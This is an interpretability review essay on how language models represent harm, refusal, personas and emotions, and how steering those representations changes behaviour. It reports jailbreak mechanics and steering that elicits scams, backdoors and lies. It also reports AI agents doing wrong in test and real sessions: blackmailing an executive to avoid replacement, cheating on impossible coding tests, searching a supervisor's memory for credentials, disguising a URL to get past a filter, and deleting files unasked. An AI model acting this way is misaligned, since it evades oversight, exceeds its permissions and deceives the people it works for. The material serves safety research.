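The refusal direction develops differently. A base model hasn't learned to refuse as a chat model does, but researchers can still compute a precursor direction from the same harmful and harmless requests. This precursor had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.01, and a stricter baseline gives 0.07, so the precursor is weak but real. It showed no sign of becoming the refusal direction as pretraining continued.

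Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the first figure covers change within pretraining and the second covers change across post-training. The moral subspaces before and after post-training have a cosine similarity of 0.757. That is still far above 0.155, so the contrast between inherited moral concepts and a mostly new refusal mechanism holds.

None of this shows what refusal reads, so Reblitz-Richardson ran an interchange test on 42 pairs of similarly worded requests with opposite intentions. In one pair, the user wants to embezzle from an employer in one request and to manage the employer's money honestly in the other. The test transplants activations from one request into the model's run on its partner, at the point where attention heads write to the token just before the reply. It then measures how far the activations move along the refusal direction and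 along a direction for approving or disapproving moral judgments.

The next step is to transplant only part of the difference. Reblitz-Richardson ranked up to 16 directions of moral content, transplanted the top *k* of them and calculated

share of effect = shift from transplanting *k* moral directions ÷ shift from transplanting everything

A share of 1 would mean that those *k* directions carry everything the reader responds to. Raising *k* step by step gives the rank sweep:

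| Moral directions transplanted | Share of effect on judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the transplant includes more directions, moral judgment keeps responding to more of the moral content, but refusal's response levels off after three directions, near the share that a single harm direction achieves alone (0.33). Random directions had almost no effect on either. OLMo-3 appears to use a good deal of its moral knowledge when asked whether an act is wrong, and much less when deciding whether to help.

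About 76% of what moves refusal lies outside even the 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal reads harm, and the harm direction lies largely outside the moral subspace, but it reproduces only a third of the full effect. Most of what makes refusal differ between the embezzler's request and the honest one is therefore something the study hasn't identified. "Refusal reads harm" fairly describes the part of the moral content that refusal uses, but it doesn't fully describe refusal.

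The sample is also small. Reblitz-Richardson ran 23 pairs first and then 19 new ones, which showed a similar but less clear plateau. Directly comparing how much the moral subspace matters to judgment and to refusal gives a difference of 0.21, but the 95% confidence interval, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The plateau is better evidence, because the interval for refusal at 16 directions, 0.13 to 0.41, stays well below judgment's 0.66.

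The sweep measures movement inside the model, but OLMo-3's behaviour complicates the picture. In a test that graded requests by how harmful the user's intention was, the model refused only about 17% of the worst ones. Another experiment suggests that judgment and refusal aren't fully separate even here. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the moral-judgment direction, refusals rose from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests, and all the original refusals remained. Ablating random directions changed nothing. It isn't clear whether moral judgment normally restrains refusal or the ablated direction merely lies close to the refusal mechanism.

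### Exceptions in other models

The results differed in Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. At layer 12, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while a single harm direction accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal and judgment were also harder to separate by ablation than an auditor who had studied only OLMo-3 would have expected. Ablating Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, while random ablations of the same size left it near 75%.

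Qwen2.5-7B falls between them. Its refusal share was 0.54, above the 0.38 for a harm direction alone, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal reads as broadly as judgment does. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model, is only correlational. During its written reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the instruction, the cosine with the harm direction was 0.977, but that figure means little because the researcher built both directions from overlapping examples.

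Only OLMo-3 therefore has the full causal test supporting the claim that refusal reads a narrow part of the harm concept, and the Llama results appear to contradict that claim. The four models differ in size, developer and type of training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

OLMo-3 gives the shared-use thesis a real example of the shared-subspace layout, but neither mechanism that reads the subspace is a planner. A model could judge acts and refuse requests without its concept of harm ever influencing what it tries to bring about.

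*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to the action path because it compares refusing harmful requests with producing harmful text. After researchers pruned the weights that models use to generate harmful responses, the models could still detect and explain harm, though they also began refusing some requests to do so. Refusal and harmful generation are at least partly separate mechanisms, since damaging either one left the other working, but both could still read the same harm representation.

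### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Attackers can exploit the gap between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and then trained the models to close it.

The similarity between the harm and refusal directions varied with depth. In Llama, it peaked around layer 12 and then fell through the late layers. A claim that the two directions are the same or different is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a layer.

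Successful attacks that gave the model a persona left the harm direction active in the prompt but suppressed the refusal direction. Successful attacks that reworded the request suppressed the harm direction but left the refusal direction active, so a model can comply even while its refusal direction is active. In both cases the harm signal was strong again once the model was writing its reply. An auditor who saw a harm concept active during a harmful answer might take it for a motive, but it could equally be part of a monitor that detected the harm and failed to stop the answer.

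HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains the two directions to become active together. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the model's activations at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, and p_refusal is the cosine between its activations just before the reply and the refusal direction. The margin m sets how active each direction must be. The penalty reaches zero only when both are active enough, so a strong harm signal can't make up for a missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the training penalises any activation of either direction. The same rules apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, to cover cases in which the model detects the harm only while writing. Further terms train the model on refusal text and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to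 the original model's.

After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more similar in the layers that HARC targeted, and the similarity carried into later layers. The table compares the original models, models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, and models trained with HARC. It shows the average success rate across four kinds of attack and the share of harmless requests in the XSTest benchmark that the models refused.

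| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models more cautious in general, while HARC made them refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. General ability barely changed. On a second benchmark of harmless requests, however, Llama's refusals rose slightly, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

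The training helped least against attacks that hide a request inside computer code, which still succeeded 29% of the time against Llama, down from 35%. Such requests hardly activate the harm direction, so the training has little to connect to refusal. Chua and colleagues also found that someone who can retrain the model can undo the protection, and they didn't test attackers who know how HARC works.

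HARC's penalty for harmful prompts rewards a stronger harm signal as well as a stronger refusal signal, so it would also strengthen the input to any action path that reads the harm direction. The benchmarks wouldn't detect this, because they measure only attacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability.

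## How the same concept can promote an action

Strengthening a model's harm concept is risky only if some part of the model turns that concept into harmful conduct. Researchers have looked for this mainly by steering, which means finding a representation that is active when the model reads about a scam, a villain or a desperate person, strengthening it, and observing what the model does. If the model starts to behave like the people in the text, the same representation both encodes other people's conduct and influences the model's own. That doesn't show whether the model also uses the representation to recognise wrongdoing and refuse. Most of these experiments didn't check this, but Anthropic's later work on features for transgressive actions in Claude Mythos Preview did.

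### Features for scams, secrecy and unsafe code

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found many candidates among the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active on scam emails, such as a message about a barrister with millions of dollars to transfer. The researchers asked the model for an email asking someone to send the user money. Such an email isn't necessarily a scam, but the model refused on the grounds that requesting money under false pretences is fraud. When they held the scam feature at ten times its highest natural value, the model wrote an email requesting $1,000,000 and promising to repay it with interest.

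This example uses one prompt and amplifies the feature beyond the strength it reaches in ordinary use. It also doesn't test an unrelated feature at the same strength, so perhaps any large enough push would have broken the refusal. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the feature "presumably" helps the model recognise scams and warn users about them, but it gave no experiment to support this, such as removing the feature and checking whether the warnings stop. The steering result counts slightly against that idea, because if the refusal had depended on the scam feature, amplifying the feature should have strengthened the refusal too. Either the refusal didn't use the feature, or the push towards writing the email was larger.

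Templeton and colleagues also examined a refusal to tell a user how to make methamphetamine. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the word "cannot" in the reply. The top contributor was a different feature, a general harm feature active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. They had therefore found one feature that promoted refusing and another that promoted scamming, but they didn't show that either did both.

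Some features that respond to problems in code can also make a model write them. One was active on security holes in programs and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Setting it to five times its maximum activation led the model to write a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A backdoor feature led the model to write a backdoor. A third feature, for coding errors, made the model expect correct code to fail. Steering can therefore distort what a model detects as well as what it does, although the two effects came from separate features.

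The researchers also found features for manipulation, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength until the right moment. They steered the model with a secrecy feature from this group, which is active on texts about covert operations and keeping things quiet. When they set the feature to five times its maximum activation, the model planned a lie to the user in a scratchpad, where it reasons before replying.

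A smaller lie gave the opposite result. When asked to forget a word, the model claimed to have done so, which its architecture doesn't allow. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this false reply. When the researchers raised the feature's activation to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. A feature that is active during a lie can therefore still promote honesty, though an auditor might assume from its activity that it helped produce the lie.

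Setting a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum activation made the model alternate between racist abuse and disgust at its own abuse. A model processes its earlier sentences as it writes, so the disgust may simply have been a response to the hateful text it had just produced. A less simple explanation is that two mechanisms could have used the same concept, one to produce the abuse and the other to condemn it.

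Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding that a model is dangerous because it contains these features. They expected any model trained on varied text to have them, since such text often describes betrayal, flattery and killer robots. They thought it more useful to ask when the features become active. They also warned that a feature's effects might differ from what the texts that activate it suggest, though they hadn't yet seen this happen.

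### Villains in the training text

Extreme steering shows what a feature can do, which may not be what it normally does. Work at OpenAI avoids part of this problem because ordinary training had increased the feature's activation before the researchers intervened.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied how narrow training on bad examples can make a model malicious in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers, with each set covering one domain, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

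To find out what had changed, the researchers applied a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to the model's middle layer before and after fine-tuning. Using 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, they picked 1,000 candidate features whose average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

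The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it is strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The second result matters more because it shows that misconduct produced by training depended on this feature.

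The feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. An auditor who found the feature unusually active would therefore have had an early warning about a model that was not yet misbehaving.

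Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas during pretraining, including bad ones, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened the personas likely to give such answers, along with the rest of those personas' behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) offers further support. Steering aligned open-weight models with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models the other way brought their rates of misalignment close to the original levels. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

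A feature learned from stories about villains can thus influence the model's own conduct. It is less clear whether the model is adopting a villain's persona. Several of the ten features in GPT-4o concerned sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features could produce factual errors. A model that gives terrible medical advice may therefore be imitating sarcasm rather than a villain.

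The evidence that the model uses the feature to detect harm is weaker. A harm detector should respond to villains and persona jailbreaks, and the feature responds to both. But the steering experiments measured misbehaviour and didn't test whether refusals of persona jailbreaks depended on the feature. OpenAI's researchers used the feature as a detector, which doesn't mean the model does. They also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version, so this kind of misalignment can evidently arise without an existing refusal mechanism.

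There may also be more than one path to action. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that pruning a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, but pruning the weights behind harmful answers to harmful requests did not. Unprompted malice and compliance with a malicious user seem to depend on at least partly different mechanisms.

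*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) proposes something close to a shared harm signal for compliance and refusal. Early layers detect that a prompt is harmful, later layers pass this information on, and a small group of neurons at the end uses it to control whether the model produces harmful text or a refusal. But a gate that sometimes lets a harmful answer through could be a faulty monitor, so it doesn't imply that the model favours harm.

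### Emotions in characters, users and the model

Some of the clearest measurements of how a concept learned from other people's behaviour affects a model's own come from research on emotions, although emotions aren't forms of wrongdoing. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They built a vector for each emotion by contrasting these stories, then removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

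The resulting vectors were also active in conversations, on both the user's words and the model's. In one test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that an executive called Kyle is about to restrict its abilities and is having an affair. The "desperate" vector became much more active on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private. It was active again as Alex reasoned its way towards blackmailing Kyle.

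The researchers then steered the model with this vector and with the "calm" vector, in a version of the test where the company is about to replace Alex. The vector they added was only 5% of the typical size of the residual stream. They did the same on a programming task with an impossible speed requirement, where the model could admit failure or cheat with code that worked only for the kind of list in the tests.

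| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one cheating transcript, the model showed no visible desperation. The blackmail figures come from an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

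The "angry" vector comes closer to a shared use. A user asked for ways to increase engagement among young, lower-income players who were spending heavily on a game with gambling-like mechanics. The vector was active as the model recognised the harm and listed its objections, before it refused. In the blackmail test, using the same vector to push the model slightly towards anger increased blackmail. However, no test showed whether the refusal depended on the vector, and the model might have refused just as firmly without any representation of anger.

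Another experiment did find that a negative emotion can deter a model. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. The "hostile" vector tended to be more active on activities the model ranked low, and adding it to the words describing an activity lowered that activity's score by 303 points on average. But adding the closely related "angry" vector while the model answered users made its replies harsher. The two experiments used different vectors, so they don't show that a single representation has both effects. They do suggest that the effect of steering depends on whether researchers steer the description of an option or the model's own reply.

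### Where sharing between self and other stops

The story vectors were active for fictional characters, users and the model, but Claude seems to use one representation for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the person they are speaking to. Sofroniew and colleagues built further vectors from dialogues in which each speaker had a separate emotion. The vector for the user's emotion during the user's turn closely resembled the vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The vector for the other speaker's emotion was nearly at right angles to both. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the user and assistant with two generic people.

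Pain shows a similar division in many more models. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from each of 25 open-weight models by comparing sentences about pain with controls about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral events. They then measured it in 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or gaslit the model, and in others the user described their own suffering. In all 25 models, harm directed at the model scored higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did, by about one standard deviation on average. Fear and negative emotion scored higher for the user's suffering.

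The direction could track harm to whoever speaks next, rather than harm to the models specifically, because the researchers took their measurements just before the reply. They tested this by swapping the roles, assigning the next speaker a character, and turning the conversation into lines from a book the user was writing. In the table, zero is a model's average across the conversations in that condition.

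| Condition | Harm to the one addressed | The other speaker's suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| User and assistant swapped | +0.46 | −0.52 |
| Next speaker is a nurse called Maria | +0.57 | −0.59 |
| Next speaker is a talking teapot | +0.59 | −0.68 |
| Lines between two characters in a book | +0.24 | −0.30 |

The gap barely changed when the next speaker was the user, a nurse or a teapot, and it shrank when the model was neither the target nor the speaker. Tagliabue and colleagues consider this consistent with tracking the next speaker but not conclusive, because a model told to be a teapot may not represent itself as one.

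Representations are therefore only partly shared between self and other, and the degree of sharing depends on the concept. An auditor can't assume that a representation that responds to a victim in the user's story will respond equally to harm the model might suffer. The implications for deception are less clear, because a deception concept has to cover harm that someone does rather than suffers, as with pain, and this study didn't compare a model's own wrongdoing with anyone else's.

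Steering along the pain direction also changed the model's choices. The main experiments used a version of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings. Without steering, the model never chose to delete photos of the user's children when it could instead press a switch connected to nothing. With steering towards pain, it chose deletion 75% of the time, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size. It chose to delete its own weights equally often. But it almost never chose to send the user a false answer, so the steering did not cause misconduct in general.

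Steering seems to have drawn the model towards the harmful button whichever question it was asked, so its choice may not have reflected a preference for harm either. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. In conversations where the user's insults had activated the direction, the unsteered model chose the harmful button in 0 of 560 cases. That button was an extreme option, so milder misconduct remains possible.

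### Influence on output is not planning

A steered model can behave worse without planning anything. Planning requires choosing an early step because of a later result. Under strong steering towards anger, for example, Alex revealed Kyle's affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that extreme anger had disrupted its planning.

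A representation can also drive misconduct without being a motive, meaning something the model's choices tend to bring about. When steered towards desperation, Alex wrote that blackmail was a way to survive. Desperation made the blackmail more likely, but it wasn't the goal. The scam-email feature looks more like a motive, because the model produced the thing the feature stands for. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature similarly made the model talk constantly about the bridge, which doesn't amount to a plan to bring one about.

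The steering methods make it hard to tell these cases apart. Wang and colleagues added the persona feature at every token, and the blackmail experiment applied its emotion vectors throughout the test. Steering this constantly could change which goal the model pursues, which steps it considers, or only how willing it is to write the next alarming sentence. Anthropic's lab notes on the two desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 are more specific. They trace one of the features to later features about acting on desperation, which is one of several steps that would have to link the concept to an action.

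There are signs that such chains exist. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts*, a tool from Anthropic's workspace research showed Claude planning blackmail before it had written anything. But reading a plan doesn't show which concepts the plan depends on. The rabbit couplet provides better evidence, though for a harmless concept, because editing the planned rhyme often changed the line that followed. None of the experiments on scams, personas, emotions or pain made a comparable edit to a concept of harm, deception or power and tracked its effects through the later steps of a plan.

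## An experiment in which one feature both promoted and stopped an action

Anthropic investigated why early versions of Claude Mythos Preview took reckless actions that users hadn't asked for, and found evidence that one feature can both promote and stop an action. When researchers strengthened features that were active during the reckless actions, the model often stopped misbehaving.

### The search for credentials

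The main example began in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature showing who made it. The environment lacked the credentials needed to sign. The model reported this, and the user replied, "But you did it before!"

The model then went looking for credentials. It inspected the program supervising its session, searched the file system, and read the code that handled credentials. Finally, it tried to extract them from the supervising program's memory. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active along the way:

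| Feature | When it was active |
|---|---|
| Security risks and data leaks | From the first inspection of the supervising program, and more strongly during the memory search |
| Unsafe and risky code | On and off throughout, with a peak when the model suggested ways to read the memory |
| Persisting after failure | After each of a series of errors |
| Fallback methods and changing approach | Alongside the persistence feature, up to the final escalation |
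| Discovering a reward (active on words like "jackpot") | More strongly as the search partly succeeded |

The features and the activation verbalizer both suggested that the model represented the search as unsafe or as crossing a boundary while it kept trying to finish the job. Neither gave clear evidence that the model knew the search was wrong. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to do what the user wanted outweighed its assessment of the risk.

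A second session shows why "unsafe" and "wrong" need to be distinguished. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then planned a way for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, but the verbalizer's output described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but did not show that it objected to doing so.

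### Steering in both directions

The researchers tested how the "unsafe and risky code" feature affected the credential search by steering the model with it at a range of strengths. They sampled many continuations of the session and measured how often the model kept searching and how often it refused.

When they subtracted the feature, the model no longer considered inspecting the supervising program and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added the feature, the search also stopped, but this time the model often called the task unsafe and declined to continue. *Section 4b*, an online summary of this part of the system card, gives approximate numbers for the plot. As the researchers added more of the feature, the search rate fell from about 90% to almost zero, and the refusal rate rose to 100%.

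An auditor who counted only searches would see the same result whether the feature was removed or strengthened, but the model's replies suggest two different effects. At its ordinary strength, the feature seems to help the model think of the risky method, which it doesn't consider without the feature. At a higher strength, the feature leads the model to refuse.

The published plot doesn't show the feature raising the rate of credential searches above its usual level. The model was already searching in about 90% of continuations, which may have left little room for an increase. Anthropic reports that moderate steering did increase the bad action in some other settings, before higher strengths led to refusal. But it doesn't identify those settings or show the results, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the increase was.

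Other researchers have found similar effects. The forum post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes vectors optimised to make a model write harmful code. These vectors often made the model refuse instead, so the researchers added a second vector to suppress refusals. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give examples from Llama 3.1 in which adding a harm direction made harmless stories darker but made the model refuse harmless requests for instructions.

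### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's explanation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and a negative connotation. A small amount of the feature makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. A large amount activates what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit", which competes with the action and eventually overrides it. If this is right, the feature is shared in the stronger sense, meaning that it has both effects within a single response.

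The researchers compared the feature's direction with their emotion vectors to support the claim that the feature has a negative connotation. The ten most similar vectors all represented unpleasant, agitated emotions. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

That similarity is small but probably not due to chance, since random directions are much closer to perpendicular. 0.13² is about 0.017, so less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length lies along any one of these emotion vectors. A small component can still have a large effect if later layers are sensitive to it, but the cosine doesn't measure that sensitivity. Ten out of ten is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because vectors for hatred, disgust and rage presumably resemble one another, so a direction close to one of them is likely to be close to the others.

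Hatred and rage don't fit the explanation especially well because, unlike guilt, they don't obviously discourage bad behaviour. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly towards anger made it more likely to blackmail. Anthropic could have tested the explanation more directly by removing the part of the feature that overlaps with the emotion vectors and steering with what remained. If the model had still refused, the refusals would not have depended on that overlap.

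Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the emotion vectors may instead be a rough proxy for how the model represents its situation, including how few options it has, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether it can undo the consequences. People describe dangerous situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would partly capture danger. On this view, the "unsafe and risky code" feature could lead to refusal by making the situation look dangerous, without the model disapproving of anything.

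Peiris also notes that Anthropic gives no similar comparison for its features about concealment, such as avoiding suspicion. It is therefore unclear whether features for wrongdoing are typically linked to unpleasant emotions. Anthropic's explanation would be more convincing if the features most similar to those emotions also led to refusal at the lowest strengths.

### Could the autoencoder have merged two features?

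The feature might merge two directions, one for risky code and another for judging that code to be unsafe. Text about security often contains both, and merging directions that usually occur together lowers the autoencoder's penalty on total feature strength. Subtracting the merged feature would then remove the idea of the risky method, and adding it would strengthen the judgement that leads to refusal.

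The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points don't learn the same features, according to the forum post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* Anthropic used only one autoencoder here. If a second autoencoder had separate features for the risky method and the judgement, and each produced only one of the two effects, the case for a shared concept would be much weaker.

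Anthropic's explanation is close to this alternative, since it describes a feature with two kinds of content. The two differ on whether the model can represent risky code without the negative connotation. A security lecturer can explain an attack without disapproving of the explanation, and a model may be able to do the same. If it can, the two kinds of content are separable, and an auditor should measure them separately.

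### Did steering create an unnatural state?

During the original session, the "unsafe and risky code" feature was active only intermittently. In the steering experiments, the researchers added it uniformly at every token, including the ordinary words around the risky steps. A model with this feature active throughout a conversation might refuse because the whole task looks dangerous. This would fit Anthropic's observation that the steered model flagged the task as unsafe.

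Anthropic reports that the bad actions disappeared well before steering degraded the model's output or made it incoherent. This makes it unlikely that the model stopped searching because steering had broken it. But a coherent answer can come from an unnatural internal state, as it did with Hewitt's optimised vectors.

Subtraction has a similar problem. An autoencoder feature can't have a negative strength, so subtracting its direction from tokens where it is inactive produces activations that wouldn't normally occur. The model might have chosen ordinary methods because the researchers pushed it towards an opposite of risky code, not because they had removed the concept of risky code. Setting the feature to zero only where it was active would test more cleanly whether the search depended on it.

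The original session also gives a reason to doubt that the feature normally prevents this kind of search. The feature was most active as the model suggested ways to read the supervising program's memory, and the model then tried to read it. The feature may have been too weak to cause a refusal, or the model's tendency to finish the task may have been stronger. The experiment shows that the feature can make the model refuse, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it.

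### Could any alarming signal have stopped the model?

The refusals might come from a general alarm response rather than from a concept of unsafe code in particular. Such a response would make the model more careful whenever something seems wrong, and steering with many different features might trigger it.

Another experiment in the same system card supports this idea. The researchers collected real Claude Code sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. They cut each session just before the action and let an early version of the model continue under different kinds of steering:

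| Steering towards | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative emotions and careful personas make it stop and think. The same pattern appeared without steering. Before destructive actions, the positive emotion vectors were more active on average, and the vectors for negative emotions and careful personas were less active.

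None of these vectors stands for unsafe code, so a model can evidently become more cautious without a circuit that reads that concept. The "unsafe and risky code" feature might make the model more careful in the same general way. It could also overlap slightly with a refusal direction, so that steering strongly with the feature would add some of that direction too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) gives evidence for this kind of accidental effect. Steering vectors meant for particular behaviours raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, which the researchers attributed to overlap with the directions involved in refusal.

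But a general alarm doesn't fully explain the results. In *Section 4b*, the emotion and persona vectors changed destructive actions by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, far less than the near-total stop in the credential search. The experiments used different situations, and perhaps different steering strengths, so this comparison is only suggestive. The effect of subtraction is harder to explain, because removing an alarm should make a dangerous search more likely or leave it unchanged, yet the model stopped considering the search. This suggests that the feature also contributed something about the risky method itself.

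Negative emotions don't always make the model more careful, either. Elsewhere in the card, the "desperate" vector became more active before the model cheated on tasks it was failing, and less active once it had found a shortcut. Peiris argues that Anthropic hasn't reconciled this with its finding that negative emotions reduce destructive actions. The idea that any unpleasant emotion triggers a single alarm would also be hard to reconcile with both findings.

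Steering with random directions of the same size would help show how much of the refusal effect is specific to the feature. Anthropic used a similar control when it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, building comparison vectors from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. It reports no such control for the credential search.

### Which parts of the model use the feature

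Even if both effects come from one concept, the experiment doesn't identify the circuits responsible. The researchers took the feature from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and didn't trace which later components read it. One component might make the risky method more likely while another makes refusal more likely, as in the score example. Steering might also cause refusal indirectly, by making the model write a sentence about the danger that then leads it to decline.

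The published plot also covers only one session. Its confidence intervals describe variation across continuations of that session, not across other sessions or features. Anthropic says it repeatedly saw strong steering suppress bad actions, but it shows the rates only for the credential search.

The model's goal in this case was probably to finish the user's task, with the unsafe search as a means. When the researchers subtracted the feature, the model kept working on the task but used a different method. If it had been aiming at unsafe code for its own sake, it should have been less likely to switch to a safe method that served the user equally well. The experiment is therefore relevant to whether one concept can affect both planning and refusal, but it gives little support to the claim that the model pursued what the concept stands for.

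### How training changed the effects of features

The steering results might not hold for the released model, because Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of it. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. A feature that promotes an action at one stage may later have little effect on it, or the opposite effect.

Based on the formula for a concept's readers, this could happen if training changed a reader's weights but not the concept's direction or strength. An auditor would then see the same feature activity before and after training, even though the feature now affected behaviour differently. Changes in what the feature represents could also contribute, especially since the researchers trained the autoencoder on only one snapshot of the model.

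Anthropic encountered this problem when it tried to explain changes in the model's conduct. It took sessions flagged for misbehaviour, cut them just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions increased most, by 35 and 25 percentage points respectively (*Section 4b*). Deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. These comparisons are imperfect because the sessions came from post-trained models and may already have contained subtle misbehaviour that the base model could imitate.

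The researchers couldn't explain the changes by looking for features that had become more or less active, because they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activity over post-training. Searching the training data for key phrases and commands sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples where training had directly rewarded very similar behaviour. Training may therefore have caused some of the misconduct by reinforcing specific habits, without changing a general concept of wrongdoing.

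Comparing the base model with the finished model would show whether the "unsafe and risky code" feature acquired its role in refusal after its role in action. If post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism, as it appears to in OLMo-3, adding the feature to the base model should produce few refusals. It might also increase the credential search at strengths that make the finished model stop. Anthropic doesn't report this comparison.

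### Later system cards

Anthropic has since found more cases in which a model represents an action as forbidden while carrying it out. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a task in which the model was told not to access the internet directly. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the web address and tried again. In its visible reasoning, the model presented this as a connection check, but the natural language autoencoder described it as a deliberate trick to get past the filter. Anthropic cautions that such descriptions show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

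The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar category, "awareness of wrongdoing". Anthropic uses it for cases where an early version of the model does something it represents as wrong or against the rules but describes as routine. In these cases, a concept of wrongdoing was active but didn't stop the action, as in the credential search before steering. Neither card has a section that repeats the steering test on features for transgressive actions, so they don't show whether strengthening the concept would have made these newer models refuse.

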